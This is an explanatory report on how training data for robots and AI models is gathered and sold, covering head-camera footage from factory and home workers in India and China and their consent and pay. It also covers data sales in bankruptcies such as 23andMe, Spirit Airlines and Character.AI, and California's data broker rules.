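One of the fastest-growing ways to record human movement for robots is to have people wear a small camera on their heads while they work. This costs far less than operating a robot by remote control, but a camera can't measure how hard a hand presses. Some people sign up and earn an hourly rate, while some factory workers wear the camera because a supervisor told them to and don't know that the recording has anything to do with robots.

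### What each method captures

Motion capture in a studio gives the most exact record of where a body is. A performer usually wears a suit with reflective markers, and cameras around the room film the markers. Software finds the same marker in several pictures and calculates its position, often to within about a millimetre. The result is a moving skeleton, and it includes objects the performer is holding only if they have markers too.

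Sensors worn on the body can record movement without a studio. Some of the 2,000 contributors to Qanat Consulting Services, an Indian company, perform tasks with motion sensors on their wrists, hands and legs, according to Dawn's *Folding clothes, making coffee and sandwich* (2026). Such sensors typically measure how each limb turns, and small errors build up as the recording runs. Gloves measure how the fingers turn, and some also measure pressure.

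In teleoperation, or remote control, an operator in a virtual-reality headset moves their arms and a robot copies them. The recording comes from the robot and includes the commands that moved its motors, so nobody has to work out how to translate human movement to a machine. China Daily (2026) reported that Joyful Embodied, a Chinese company, plans a hall of more than 3,000 square metres for teleoperation in Fujian, where sensors will also capture joint movement and pressure. Local governments in China have set up dozens of robot training centres, according to SiliconANGLE's *China is employing armies of human ‘cyber laborers’ to train humanoid robots* (2026).

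NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) describes young men at Objectways, an Indian data company, who wear cameras on their heads and use hand-held claws like a robot's to screw the tops on and off bottles about 100 times. The claws restrict them to movements that a robot with similar hands could make, whereas people in ordinary egocentric video use their own hands.

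*AoE*, a paper that proposes collecting video with a phone in a wearable holder, compares what it costs to equip one person.

| Method | Equipment per person | What the recording contains |
|---|---|---|
| Remote control of a robot | Over $50,000 | Images, joint positions and motor commands |
| Gloves or headset | Over $2,000 | Hand and finger positions, sometimes pressure |
| Hand-held gripper | $300 to $800 | Video and the gripper's movements |
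| Phone or camera worn on the body | Under $20, if the person already owns the phone or camera | Video of the hands, often with sound |

The paper rates its own method four out of five for data quality, compared with five for remote control and one for ordinary web video. Self-ratings can be biased, but market prices also suggest that remote control produces better data. In China, an hour of remote-control data sells for roughly 500 to 1,000 yuan ($74 to $148), while an hour recorded with portable devices and no robot sells for 100 to 300 yuan ($15 to $44). These prices come from *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* (易, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu.

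### What a camera misses

A seamstress can feel when two layers of cloth have slipped and adjusts her grip before the stitching goes wrong. A video shows her adjusting her grip but doesn't record what she felt.

Rajeshkumar Ramaswamy of Objectways gave NPR a simpler example. Many Indians eat from stainless steel plates, which a robot can grip hard or even drop, but the same pressure would break a ceramic plate. Partly for this reason, Objectways also pays Americans to film their housework for its American clients. The footage shows a robot what an American kitchen looks like, but it doesn't measure pressure.

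Some of the missing information is easier to recover. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) reports that developers have begun to ask for footage from the wrist, because a head camera often can't see the moment when a hand touches an object. Two cameras side by side help software estimate depth. Software can also reconstruct the hand's position in three dimensions, though it has to guess where the fingers are when an object hides them.

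The remaining difficulty is that robot hands can't make all the movements human hands can. A person may roll a screw between thumb and finger, which a two-fingered claw can't do. Developers therefore tend to combine human video with data from robots. Nvidia has reported that human video improves a robot's performance. But Alan Fern, a robotics professor at Oregon State University, told Rest of World that the idea that enough remote-control data and video will produce robots that can work anywhere is "just very unproven".

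Simulation is even cheaper, since a developer can run a virtual robot as many times as needed. But simulators don't accurately reproduce the weight of real objects or how they bend and slip, and video lacks much the same information.

### Two kinds of worker in Tamil Nadu

Shoba Kirubakaran packs aprons at a textile factory in Karur, in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. When NPR met her in October 2026, she was wearing a camera for the third time. "Nobody told me anything about it," she said. She learned from the reporter that the footage was for training robots to do her job. She earns $90 a month working six days a week from about nine to six, or about 38 cents an hour if breaks count as working time.

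In Chennai, in the same state, Nagireddy Sriramyachandra straps a phone to her head and films herself slicing mangoes. Her app sounds a warning when her hands are out of view. She knows what the video is for and says she may buy a robot herself one day. Objectways pays her 250 rupees, a little over $2, for an hour of video, which is more than five times what Kirubakaran earns for an hour in the factory. The gap in pay per hour worked is a little smaller, because she also has to set up each task.

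Objectways also runs studios that look like furnished flats. Rani N., a 21-year-old engineering graduate, told AFP that she films about 90 clips a day there, each around four minutes long, or about six hours of footage. She had been folding a towel on nearly every part of the bed. After several thousand hours of filming, the company changes the wallpaper to give clients some variety.

Objectways also supplies cameras to factories. In May 2026, AFP reporters saw eight people wearing its cameras and smart glasses at a textile factory in Karur. The company therefore deals with both people who chose to make recordings and people whose employer allowed the cameras.

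### Egolab.AI and the garment workers

Two teenagers founded Egolab.AI in January 2026 to collect first-person video from Indian factories. Build AI, an American company with equally young founders, bought it in March. Egolab offered factory owners a free report on their workers' productivity in return for the footage, according to Scroll's *How big tech is harnessing the data of Indian factory workers*. One sample report ranked the "best worker" and the "worst worker". It also recorded people from other stations gathering near the wearer of camera 2 between 2:00 and 3:30 p.m.

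Workers at two garment factories near Delhi wore the cameras in March and April. One factory belongs to Pearl Global Industries, which supplies Zara, Gap and Primark, and the other to a smaller, unrelated company, Pearl Apparel. openDemocracy interviewed 20 of these workers for an investigation that The Wire republished. They had either not been told why they were wearing the cameras or been given reasons that didn't mention robots. Staff at Pearl Apparel said the footage would show clients the quality of the work, which would bring in orders and pay rises. A manager there had heard it was for "output and time calculation". At Pearl Global, a supervisor told a tailor, Sonu Kumar, that it was for "training", without saying who or what would be trained.

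Some of these explanations were partly true, since Egolab did offer productivity reports. Managers also seem to have known little. A human resources manager at Pearl Apparel said senior management had not told her department what the videos were for, so staff told workers that they would be used to train future colleagues.

The tailor Ankush Yadav and his friends didn't believe what they heard, so they opened the cameras, put the memory cards in their phones and found three-minute clips of their hands and their conversations. Others complained that the cameras got hot and gave them headaches. Workers took the cameras off, switched them off or didn't put them back on after going to the toilet. The manager at Pearl Apparel said no one wore the camera for a full eight-hour shift.

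The recording stopped after about two weeks, but it's unclear whether the workers' resistance ended the project. Strikes over wages were disrupting the area at the same time, and workers told Scroll that the camera team had originally asked for only one week. The resistance must still have spoiled a good deal of footage, and openDemocracy presents it as an example for others.

The workers received cartons of mango drink in return. At the rate Objectways pays at home, a tailor would have earned 24,000 rupees for 12 days of eight-hour recordings, or 12,000 rupees for wearing the camera for half of each shift. Kumar's monthly salary was 15,108 rupees before the strikes and 18,500 after.

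Egolab's sales material says that workers "opt in voluntarily" and can withdraw at any time. Workers at Pearl Global told Scroll that nobody had asked for their consent, in writing or aloud. Scroll put this to Arnav Kabra, Egolab's head of business operations, who replied that the company had obtained consent for the device "in our own way". He did not explain how, and did not answer later calls. Even if workers did agree to wear the device, that would not mean they had agreed to the sale of its recordings. Egolab, Build AI and the two garment companies did not respond to openDemocracy.

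Other Indian factories seem to have worked on similar terms. GoodElectronics' *Indian factory workers raise concerns over AI data collection and automation* summarises a Guardian investigation from June 2026, which found that factories were paid to take part while workers reported getting nothing extra. The data companies defended themselves by saying that factory management had given permission.

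### From 10 yuan to 300 in China

A sewing worker whom 易 calls Zhang Li got a better deal than the tailors near Delhi. Her factory offered 10 yuan an hour on top of her wages for wearing a camera, and soon almost everyone there wore one. Workers knew about the money, but many gave little thought to where the videos would go.

| Person recorded | Payment for the footage |
|---|---|
| Tailors near Delhi (Egolab.AI) | A mango drink |
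| Zhang Li, Chinese garment factory | 10 yuan an hour on top of wages (about $1.50) |
| Home worker in Chennai (Objectways) | 250 rupees per hour of video (just over $2) |
| Gao Bo, home worker in Shandong | 20 yuan an hour ($3) |
| Users of a Chinese gig platform, Mifeng | 20 to 45 yuan per accepted hour ($3 to $6.60), less equipment rental |

Zhang's 10 yuan is a small fraction of the 100 to 300 yuan an hour that the footage sells for, but the company selling it doesn't keep the whole difference. It has to buy cameras that wear out, find factories, supervise the recording, transfer and clean the files, and label what happens in them. An order may also pass through several subcontractors, each of which needs to be paid, before it reaches the factory.

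Rejected footage raises all of these costs. The camera slips, a sleeve covers the hands or the worker stops halfway through a task. The collector may then reject the clip, and the buyer can reject more later, so the hours that workers record, the hours that pass the first check and the hours that somebody pays for are all different. In general:

cost per hour sold = cost per hour recorded / share of hours that the buyer accepts

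Suppose a company pays the worker 10 yuan for each recorded hour and spends another 40 on everything else, and buyers accept half of the footage. The 40 yuan and the acceptance rate are invented. Each hour sold then costs the company 100 yuan. At the lowest price in the range, 100 yuan, the company breaks even, and at the highest, 300 yuan, it makes 200. The worker gets 20 yuan per hour sold, or between 7% and 20% of the price. If the company licenses the same hour to several developers, its profit grows with each sale, but the worker still gets 20 yuan.

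People who record for gig platforms bear some of the cost themselves. Mifeng, which grew out of the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, rents cameras to the public. Its staff mentioned pay of 45 yuan an hour at a launch event, but that figure includes the highest daily bonus. The basic rate is 20 yuan per accepted hour. 易 recorded half an hour of wiping tables and similar chores. The platform accepted a little over 20 minutes and paid less than 10 yuan.

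The rental costs 19 yuan a day during promotions and about 39 otherwise. Someone who records for four hours and has 70% of it accepted would earn 56 yuan before any bonus. After rental, they would keep 37 yuan at the promotional rate or about 17 at the normal rate, which is roughly 9 or 4 yuan per hour of recording. Zhang's extra 10 yuan is more than either hourly amount, and she was earning her wages at the same time.

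Prices in other countries may be similar to those in China. Scroll quotes an estimate of spending by robotics laboratories of $1.5 billion to $50 billion over two to three years, for 100 million to 1 billion hours of footage. If the lower spending figure goes with the lower number of hours, and the higher with the higher, the price is $15 to $50 an hour, close to the Chinese range.

### Ten million hours

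In April 2026 the Chinese online retailer JD.com announced a plan to collect 10 million hours of video in two years. It expects to involve up to 600,000 people, including 100,000 of its own employees. If all 600,000 took part, each would record an average of about 17 hours. In Suqian, the home city of JD.com's founder, residents of one neighbourhood earn money by filming their chores, and staff at a kiwifruit farm and a care centre for the elderly wear cameras at work.

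Figure, an American company that makes humanoid robots, collects video through its own app, Index, which launched in August 2026 and pays people to film everyday tasks such as cooking and tidying. 易 reports, citing Figure's chief executive, that users in 112 countries had uploaded 37.5 million clips by October. The count doesn't show whether Figure has collected more video than JD.com, because a clip can be any length. If the clips were as long as Rani N.'s, they would amount to 2.5 million hours.

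Memories.ai, a company in San Francisco, says that its network recorded more than a million hours in one month and that the company is aiming for over 10 million by March 2027. It sells to robot developers and says it also sells to three of the five leading AI laboratories, which it won't name.

These companies want so many people partly because variety matters more than volume. Li Zhongyu, a roboticist at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, told 易 that a video repeated 100,000 times may last 100,000 hours but adds hardly any useful information. Recordings of two people making coffee in different kitchens are more useful than two recordings of the same person making it. Changing the wallpaper in a studio is a poor substitute for this kind of variety. Recording in real homes and workplaces provides much more of it, but also captures people who never agreed to be recorded.

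### Whether an employee can say no

Someone who films her own kitchen for Objectways can stop, although she loses the income. Refusing is much harder when an employer asks. Veena Devi, who worked at Pearl Apparel, took her camera off because it hurt her head, but her supervisor kept telling her to put it back on. Fewer than 20% of factory employees in India have a written contract, according to The Wire, so most have little protection if they annoy a manager. Kirubakaran told NPR that she doesn't know how to do any other job.

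The workers near Delhi accepted cameras in the morning and then secretly switched them off, which is evidence that they didn't feel free to refuse.

Extra pay makes the exchange fairer, as it did in Zhang's factory, but doesn't by itself make it voluntary. Where nearly everyone wears a camera, a worker who declines stands out. A factory could reduce the pressure to take part by letting workers sign up privately with the data company, which would pay them directly and not tell the employer who had refused. That wouldn't help much on an open factory floor, where anyone can see who is wearing a camera.

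People who aren't told what a recording is for have no chance to object to that use. Kumar said he would have preferred not to wear the device if he had known it was for training a robot. Nagraj, a grocer in Bengaluru, knew the purpose when he wore a camera in his shop for five days. He told Kava (2026), in *Bengaluru market vendors hired to train AI robots that could replace them*, that it was "so a robot can learn what humans do". By then he had received two days' pay. He also owned the shop, so he had no supervisor to tell him to continue.

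The camera also filmed Nagraj's customers as they handed over money, and he could not consent for them. In factories, the cameras record whoever sits at the next machine, and Egolab's sample report used the footage to comment on workers who had only stopped by. One worker told Scroll that the device made it impossible to speak to a spouse in private. In JD.com's care centre, elderly residents could appear in the footage while staff helped them.

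Pronto, an Indian company that sends domestic workers to people's houses, tested cameras on its staff and says customers could choose whether to allow the recording. Pasi (2026) points out in *Egocentric Data Collection and India's Governance Gap* that the privacy rules all concerned the customer and hardly mentioned the worker wearing the camera. India's technology ministry is looking into the scheme.

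Companies often rely on the person recording to protect other people's privacy. The app described in *AoE* lets users cut sensitive moments before they upload a video, and its terms require them to avoid including personal information. Those terms also transfer all intellectual property in the video to the platform on upload, so a user who later notices her daughter in the background would have to rely on the company's goodwill or on privacy law. Egolab says it blurs faces and mutes voices before it passes footage on, but the memory cards that Yadav opened still contained the conversations. People can also be identified by how they move, even when their faces are blurred.

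### Training a replacement

Many of the workers doubt that a robot will take their job soon. One at Pearl Global told Scroll that a robot might manage a shirt, but asked whether it could ever stitch a coat properly. Ravi Shankar, who runs Objectways, thinks that in India robots will cost more than people. He says his Indian clients want them for work that is hard to staff, such as tapping rubber trees or removing the stems from chillies. Shankar has an interest in reassuring people, but Astha Kapoor of the Aapti Institute, a research group critical of this trade, agrees that robots will cost more.

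The figures support them for now. One home robot already on sale costs $20,000, more than Kirubakaran would earn in 18 years. A robot could work at night, and prices may fall, but electricity in parts of India is expensive and unreliable.

The larger danger to her may come from abroad. Her factory packs aprons for a foreign brand. If robots made it cheap enough to sew and pack them close to the customer, the brand could move its orders out of Karur even if no robots were used there. Wages in India would then be a poor guide to how safe the jobs are.

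Individual consent offers almost no protection against this. A developer with 10 million hours of footage would not miss Kirubakaran's recordings, so her decision would make almost no difference to when a robot could do her job. It is therefore rational for each worker to take the money, even if all would be better off refusing together. Kapoor argues for collective rights over such data for this reason. A union could bargain for a share of the revenue or for retraining, which no single tailor could demand. Workers at Pearl Global won a pay rise by stopping work together that spring, although the dispute was about wages, not cameras.

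### India's data protection law

India's *Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* allows a company to process personal data only with consent or for certain listed "legitimate uses". Consent must be free, specific, informed and unconditional. The company must give people notice of what data it wants and why, and they can withdraw their consent later. A worker who wears a camera because she fears losing her job, or who believes it is for checking the quality of shirts, has not given such consent.

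These duties do not apply yet. The government issued the detailed rules on 13 November 2025 and is introducing them in stages. The main ones take effect on 13 May 2027, according to Sharma's *The $1 trillion digital ambition hits its regulatory clock*. In November 2026, Free Press Journal's *India's DPDP Rules Put Ransomware Attacks Under The Scanner* still gave May 2027 as the start, with penalties of up to 2.5 billion rupees, or about $26 million. The rules on sending data abroad, where many of the buyers are, were not in force by September 2026 either, according to Dhumal's *The DPDP cross-border transfer rules aren't live yet*. Egolab's sales material claimed that its recording complied with the act, but this offered little reassurance because the consent duties were still a year away.

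Even after May 2027, an employer will not always need consent, because one of the legitimate uses covers processing "for the purposes of employment" or to protect the employer from loss or liability. DLA Piper's *Key employer obligations under India’s new data protection regime* quotes examples such as preventing corporate espionage. Economic Laws Practice's *Processing employee related data* (2026) adds providing services or benefits that an employee has asked for.

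Lawyers disagree about how far this goes, or at least find it hard to tell. Soon after the act passed, AZB & Partners (2023) asked whether employers now had a blanket exemption, and noted that the wording is not tied to the traditional employer-employee relationship. Dubey and Kundra, in *Navigating Legitimate Use Exemption for Employee Data*, also find several ambiguities in the act.

Pasi suggests separating the two uses of the footage. A factory that records workers to measure their productivity could plausibly say that it is protecting itself from loss, but selling the same footage to a robot developer would fall outside the exemption. This seems the better reading, because nobody needs to sell film of a tailor's hands to employ him, and Egolab was not his employer. However, a factory could still make him wear the camera, and he could refuse the sale only if he knew about it.

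The act also applies only to personal data. At Pearl Global, the camera team wrote down each device's serial number next to the ID of the worker who wore it, so the footage was clearly about identifiable people when it was collected. Once Egolab has removed the IDs, blurred the faces and mixed the clips with thousands of others, it could argue that the footage is no longer personal data and that the workers have no further say. Pasi notes that the act contains no explicit test for when data stops being personal. If that happens before the footage is sold, the consent rules may not cover the sale, which the workers near Delhi knew nothing about.

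## What happens to personal data when its holder goes bankrupt?

When a US company goes bankrupt, its managers can usually sell its data, along with its furniture and patents, to pay its creditors. The new owner has to follow the terms people agreed to with the old company only if a law, a contract or the judge's order requires it.

### Why data goes to the creditors

When a company files for bankruptcy, everything it owns goes into an estate, and whoever runs the estate must raise as much money as possible for the creditors. Section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code lets the person running the estate sell assets with a judge's approval. PPC Land (2026) reports that the court authorised sales free of creditors' claims for Spirit Airlines, a US carrier that stopped flying in May 2026. The airline's lenders can therefore pursue the money from a sale but not the data itself.

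An ordinary contract gives customers little protection once a company is insolvent. If the company breaks a promise to keep their data private, they can claim damages, but only as unsecured creditors, who often get a few cents on the dollar. In 2000 Toysmart, a failing online toy shop, tried to sell its customer list after promising never to share it. The Federal Trade Commission sued, and in 2005 Congress added a rule on such sales to the Bankruptcy Code.

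The rule applies if the company's privacy policy, on the day it files for bankruptcy, prohibits passing personal information to outsiders. The company may then sell the information only if the sale fits the policy or the court approves it. For the court to approve it, a consumer privacy ombudsman must first be appointed to advise the court. The judge must then hold a hearing, consider the terms of the sale and find that nobody has shown it would break another law. The ombudsman can describe what customers stand to lose and suggest safeguards, but can't veto the sale.

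This protection has two large gaps. Many companies now write in their privacy policies that data may pass to a buyer, so a sale fits the policy and the rule doesn't require an ombudsman. The rule also covers only details that people gave to obtain a product or service for personal or household use, so it applies to a passenger's address but not to an employer's files on its staff.

| Company | People described | Buyer | Price | Position on 5 December 2026 |
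|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23andMe | About 15 million customers | TTAM Research Institute | $305 million | Sold in July 2025 |
| Spirit Airlines | Current and former staff | Google | $10 million | Judge approved the sale |
| Character.AI | More than 21 million US accounts, before the exclusion of minors | Smirks and Pangs Acquisition | $32 million | Awaiting a hearing |

### 23andMe's genetic data

23andMe, which sells DNA tests to consumers, filed for bankruptcy in March 2025. The drug company Regeneron won the first auction with a bid of $256 million. TTAM, a non-profit founded by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki, then outbid Regeneron. The final price comes to about $20 a customer, but it covers a working business as well as the data.

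More than 30 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale, mainly over privacy. Many settled or dropped their opposition, but California, Kentucky, Tennessee, Texas and Utah still opposed it when the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri ruled. The judge considered their objections and the recommendations of the ombudsman, law professor Neil Richards, and approved the sale in June 2025.

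23andMe's policy told customers that their data could change hands in a bankruptcy. But some states' genetic privacy laws require a person's express consent before a company passes DNA data to a third party. The structure of the deal made it harder to argue that the sale needed this consent. 23andMe moved its assets into a new subsidiary and sold the subsidiary to TTAM, so the data stayed in the subsidiary, though a new owner now controlled it.

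TTAM agreed to keep 23andMe's privacy policy, including customers' right to delete their data and withdraw from research. It also agreed to require any later buyer of the genetic data to adopt the same policies. By June 2025, about 1.9 million customers had asked for their data to be deleted. The right to delete gives customers a real choice, but it doesn't help people who took a test years ago and never heard about the bankruptcy.

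### Spirit's internal records

Google wants Spirit Airlines' records to improve AI models, a purpose the airline never had for them, Bomey (2026) reported in *Google pays $10M for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents*. George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) lists about 30 million lines of code and more than 175,000 employee records in the sale. The sale excludes 97.5 million passenger profiles and about 50 million loyalty-programme records.

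The archive was first reported to hold about 100 million emails and 500 million messages on Microsoft Teams, a workplace chat program. Even if the whole $10 million price was for these messages, it comes to only about 1.7 cents each. A November court filing listed 1.9 billion emails and 664 million Teams items, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Commits Are for Sale* (2026). That lowers the price to about 0.4 cents each, though the higher count may include duplicates, since an email to 50 colleagues sits in 50 mailboxes. A flight attendant who wrote 5,000 messages would account for about $83 of the price on the first count and about $20 on the second.

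The messages are worth more together than separately. 科创板日报's *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026) gives the example of a support ticket about an employee who can't log in. Engineers discuss the cause in chat, somebody emails the solution, and the code history records the repair. A model trained on all four can learn how people solved the problem. Constantin's *Google picked and paid for the firm anonymising the Spirit Airlines data* (2026) points out that the sale agreement of 14 August therefore required the de-identified records to stay linked. However, these links also make re-identification easier.

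Under the same agreement, Google could choose the firm that removed the identifying details, had to pay it and could comment on its work. Constantin fairly calls this standard commercial drafting, but it gave the staff no part in checking the result. A rival bid could have been worse for them. According to Airways, Mercor, which supplies training data, offered the same $10 million if it could de-identify the records with its own tools. Spirit's advisers preferred Google's bid because a third party would do that work. Mercor remained the reserve bidder at $7.5 million.

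The Association of Flight Attendants found Spirit Airlines' plan to sell its workers' data "buried" in the bankruptcy papers, according to CWA District 2-13's *AFA-CWA Raises Alarm Over Personal Data Auction*, and the union's objection postponed the hearing set for 19 August. The records went back to 1986 and included payroll and tax forms. Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji (2026), in *Spirit Airlines Is Selling Its Workers’ Data. That Can’t Fly*, note that the original agreement mentioned consumers' privacy but not employees'. Both are lawyers at EPIC, a privacy group that filed a brief supporting the union. In October, 121 members of Congress warned Google and Spirit that removing names might not make the records anonymous, Smalley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers warn Google could expose Spirit Airlines data*.

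The ombudsman did not settle the employees' complaint. The ombudsman's report that month found that Google and Spirit had taken "consequential steps" to protect consumers, according to Law360's *Spirit's Data Sale To Google Protects Consumers, Court Told*. It recommended approving the sale with passengers' personal information left out.

The union bargained for protections for staff and withdrew its objection on 9 November after Google agreed to exclude health records, drug and alcohol tests, safety and disciplinary records, and identity documents. An independent assessor, chosen in consultation with the unions, will review the de-identified data. Google must also keep the data confidential, process it in a secure environment and not try to re-identify anyone, according to Shepardson (2026), in *Google agrees to additional privacy protections in Spirit Airlines data sale*.

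Judge Sean Lane approved the sale from the bench on 17 November. He found that the de-identification procedures comply with data protection law, according to a court filing cited in Smalley's *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google* (2026). EconoTimes' *Google Wins $10 Million Bid for Spirit Airlines Data* (2026) reports that the union had made its withdrawal conditional on a written order that materially matched the text it had filed. Most US workers don't belong to a union, so at another company there might have been nobody to read the filings on their behalf.

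### Character.AI's conversations

Character.AI, which runs an app for talking to invented characters, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Users often tell these characters things they would tell no one else. The data for sale includes chat logs, IP addresses, locations and "risk scores" for users, according to *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off* (Dupré, 2026).

The US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases, asked for an ombudsman, as did 39 states and the District of Columbia. The company replied that its privacy policy already allowed the transfer. On 30 October the judge encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026).

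California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, says the company promised users that it would not sell their data. He and the company could both be quoting accurately, because privacy policies often say that a company doesn't sell personal data and, further down, that the data may pass to a new owner if the business is sold. Few users would read the second statement as an exception to the first.

The buyer was also hard to assess. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition was formed on 13 November, and a day later Character.AI chose its $10 million offer as the opening bid. The company tried to keep the backer secret, but the judge would let the bid stand only if the backer was disclosed, and it was the investment firm Octave Advisors, according to Dupré's *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026). The auction raised the price of the app and its data to $32 million. Disney would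 pay a further $20 million for other intellectual property, Novara Media's *Chatbot Firm Linked to Teen Suicide Wants to Sell Private Chats* (2026) reports.

After the states protested, Character.AI agreed to leave minors' accounts out of the sale. The states count 2.1 million of these, but the company can exclude only the users it recognises as minors, and some will have lied about their age. The buyer promises to keep the app running with "high safety and privacy standards", which is much vaguer than Google's terms and doesn't rule out training models on the conversations. Forty-two state attorneys general oppose the sale, and the court has scheduled a hearing for 7 December.

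De-identification is of little use here, because users who return to the app will expect to find their old chats in their own accounts.

### Failed start-ups, and some that haven't failed

Most start-ups that close do so without going through bankruptcy court. They pay their debts, distribute anything left and dissolve, so they do not need a public notice, hearing or ombudsman before selling their data.

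SimpleClosure, which handles such closures, began selling data for its clients in April 2026. Buyers usually pay $10,000 to $100,000 for a start-up's chat archive, emails and code, according to heise online's *Lucrative internal data*, which put the total that spring at more than $1 million from almost 100 data sets. If the total was close to $1 million, the average price was near the bottom of that range. By October SimpleClosure had handled more than 150 deals and expected to return over $10 million to start-ups by the end of the year, so either prices had risen or it expected many more sales in the remaining months.

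Keelan Miskell, who closed a crypto start-up, netted about $25,000 for its code and expected around $15,000 more for its workspace data, according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article. The money from such sales typically goes to senior creditors and investors, not to the employees who wrote the messages. Sunset, a rival of SimpleClosure, has no published tests of such data's value to go by, so it prices an archive by the number of staff, the company's age, the volume of data and how the team used its tools.

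SpaceX has discussed buying customer records from defunct start-ups to train its Grok model, according to Constantin's *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models* (2026).

Companies still in business also get offers for their data. Eight days after the software start-up Warmly announced its sale to HubSpot, Mercor offered Warmly up to $300,000 for its chats, code history, documents and transcripts of staff meetings, 科创板日报 reports. Warmly's founder refused that offer and several others. In June 2026 Google emailed some makers of popular Android apps, offering to pay them to share their code. The email did not mention AI, but a page it linked to did, according to SmarterArticles.

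Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji worry that such sales will encourage employers to collect as much data as they can about their staff in case the business goes bankrupt. This seems unlikely at a large company, since $10 million is very little to an airline that owed billions. It is more plausible at a small start-up, where keeping every chat message costs almost nothing and the archive may be one of the few things the company can sell.

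### Whether consent binds the next owner

A company that acquires personal data is not automatically bound by the terms people originally consented to. If a buyer acquires the whole company, as TTAM in effect did, the company's existing promises still apply, though the new owner can often change the privacy policy for the future. A buyer that acquires only the data must follow the terms it agrees to, the judge's orders and any privacy law that applies.

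A contract between buyer and seller gives weak protection to the people whose data is sold. Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji argue that Spirit's staff could not enforce Google's contractual promise not to re-identify them. Writing the promise into a court order is better because the judge can punish a breach. According to Airways, Google must also impose the same ban on anyone it passes Spirit's records to. But the staff can't see what Google does with the records internally.

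The stronger alternative is to ask people for consent again. The law professor Ifeoma Ajunwa told MIT Technology Review that employers should get express consent before selling workers' data, though no federal law bans such sales. Creditors would object that this can destroy the data's value. Spirit could not have found everyone it had employed since 1986, and many would not have replied. Creditors can also include suppliers and staff, who may lose money if a sale is blocked.

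How much consent to require should depend on what the buyer will do with the data. A 23andMe customer whose results stay in the same service, under the same policy, loses little if she gets clear notice and time to delete them. But a Spirit flight attendant who discussed a colleague's illness on Teams as part of her job did not thereby agree to help train Google's software. When the data will serve a new purpose, the sale should exclude personal messages by default, unless the people who wrote them agree. Spirit could still have sold its code and much of its operational data under that rule. In both cases, people need the choice before the sale closes, because withdrawing later won't undo any training already done.

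## Which laws reach these markets, and what alternatives are proposed?

Most US privacy rules for data brokers stop applying once a broker has removed identifying details from the data. The main exception is a national security rule that restricts sales to China and five other countries. The EU is building a system in which public bodies decide who may use health records. Laws on patient authorisation, voice recordings and copyright also apply, as does India's data protection act for workers filmed there.

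### California's Delete Act

California, Oregon, Texas and Vermont require data brokers to register, according to Bloomberg Law's *Data Broker Rules from Regulators May Catch Businesses Off Guard*. California's Delete Act of 2023 also lets people have their data deleted. Since January 2026, residents have been able to send a single request to every registered broker through a state website called DROP. Since 1 August, brokers have had to check for new requests at least every 45 days and delete the data, with limited exceptions, according to *Delete Request and Opt-Out Platform (DROP)* from CalPrivacy, the state's privacy agency.

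DROP sends brokers hashed identifiers rather than a readable list of names, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Text of Proposed Regulations* (2026). An identifier might be a scrambled email address or a scrambled combination of name, birth date and ZIP code. The broker hashes its own records in the same way and looks for matches, much as hospitals do when they link records through tokens. A de-identified archive has no email addresses or names left to match.

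A deletion request covers data held by the broker, its service providers and its contractors. A developer that has already licensed a copy is normally none of these, so in the AI trade a request mostly prevents future sales and doesn't remove that developer's copy or change a model trained on it.

Brokers complied poorly with California's earlier rules. For *Privacy Without Remedy* (2026), Gueorguieva, King and colleagues checked the websites of all 522 registered brokers and found that only 9% published all the required figures on privacy requests. In a sample of 250 brokers, 43% made it impossible for people to use all their rights, and 64% had at least one feature that made a request harder, such as several forms asking for the same details. DROP should help with deletion because people no longer have to use the brokers' own forms, but it can't confirm that a broker has deleted anything.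 Independent audits don't start until 2028, and people generally can't sue a broker that ignores their requests.

The penalties could be large if the agency detects a violation. The act sets a fine of $200 a day for failing to register and for each deletion request that a broker fails to carry out. A broker that ignored 1,000 deletion requests for 45 days could owe $9 million. In September 2026 the agency announced a fine of $36,400 for SalesIntel Research, which had registered late, according to Rutan & Tucker's *California Data Broker Developments*.

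Brokers must also tell the state whether they have sold data to developers of generative AI or shared it with them. In the 2026 registry, which lists more than 500 brokers, 32 sell to such developers, according to Stanford HAI's *Regulating Data Brokers in the Age of AI* (2026). The registry doesn't show what a developer did with the data. Brokers fill in their own entries and can get them wrong. EPIC's *The Data Brokers Selling US Data to Foreign Actors, According to California* (2026) named 33 companies from their entries, and seven of them replied that the entries were mistaken.

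### Would Protege have to register?

California defines a data broker as a business that knowingly collects the personal information of people with whom it has no direct relationship and sells it to third parties. Whether Protege fits this definition depends on the data in question.

| Data licensed | Does the Delete Act probably cover it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital records de-identified under HIPAA | No | California exempts them |
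| Released films and broadcast programmes | Mostly no | Information from widely distributed media is generally not "personal information" |
| Unpublished footage | Yes, if people are identifiable | They dealt with the film-maker, not the broker |
| Recorded conversations | Yes, if speakers are identifiable | They dealt with each other or a call centre |
| Motion capture | Unclear | It depends on whether someone could reasonably link the movement to the performer |

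The California Civil Code's *Section 1798.146* (2023) sets two conditions for the hospital records exemption. The holder must have de-identified the data by a method that HIPAA accepts, and the data must come from patient information that a regulated body, such as a hospital, originally held. A hospital's chest scans would qualify. Heart readings that a customer gave directly to a fitness company probably would not, so a broker would have to meet California's general test for de-identified data. The exemption ends if anyone re-identifies the records.

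*Section 1798.99.80* of the California Civil Code applies the same exemption to the definition of a data broker. The Delete Act's deletion duty has a matching exception, which *California Delete Act Exemptions* (Zwicky, 2026) quotes for Vermont's legislators. A company that licensed only de-identified hospital records would therefore probably not have to register, however many patients the records covered. Some of the largest sellers of health data may be missing from the list of 32 for this reason.

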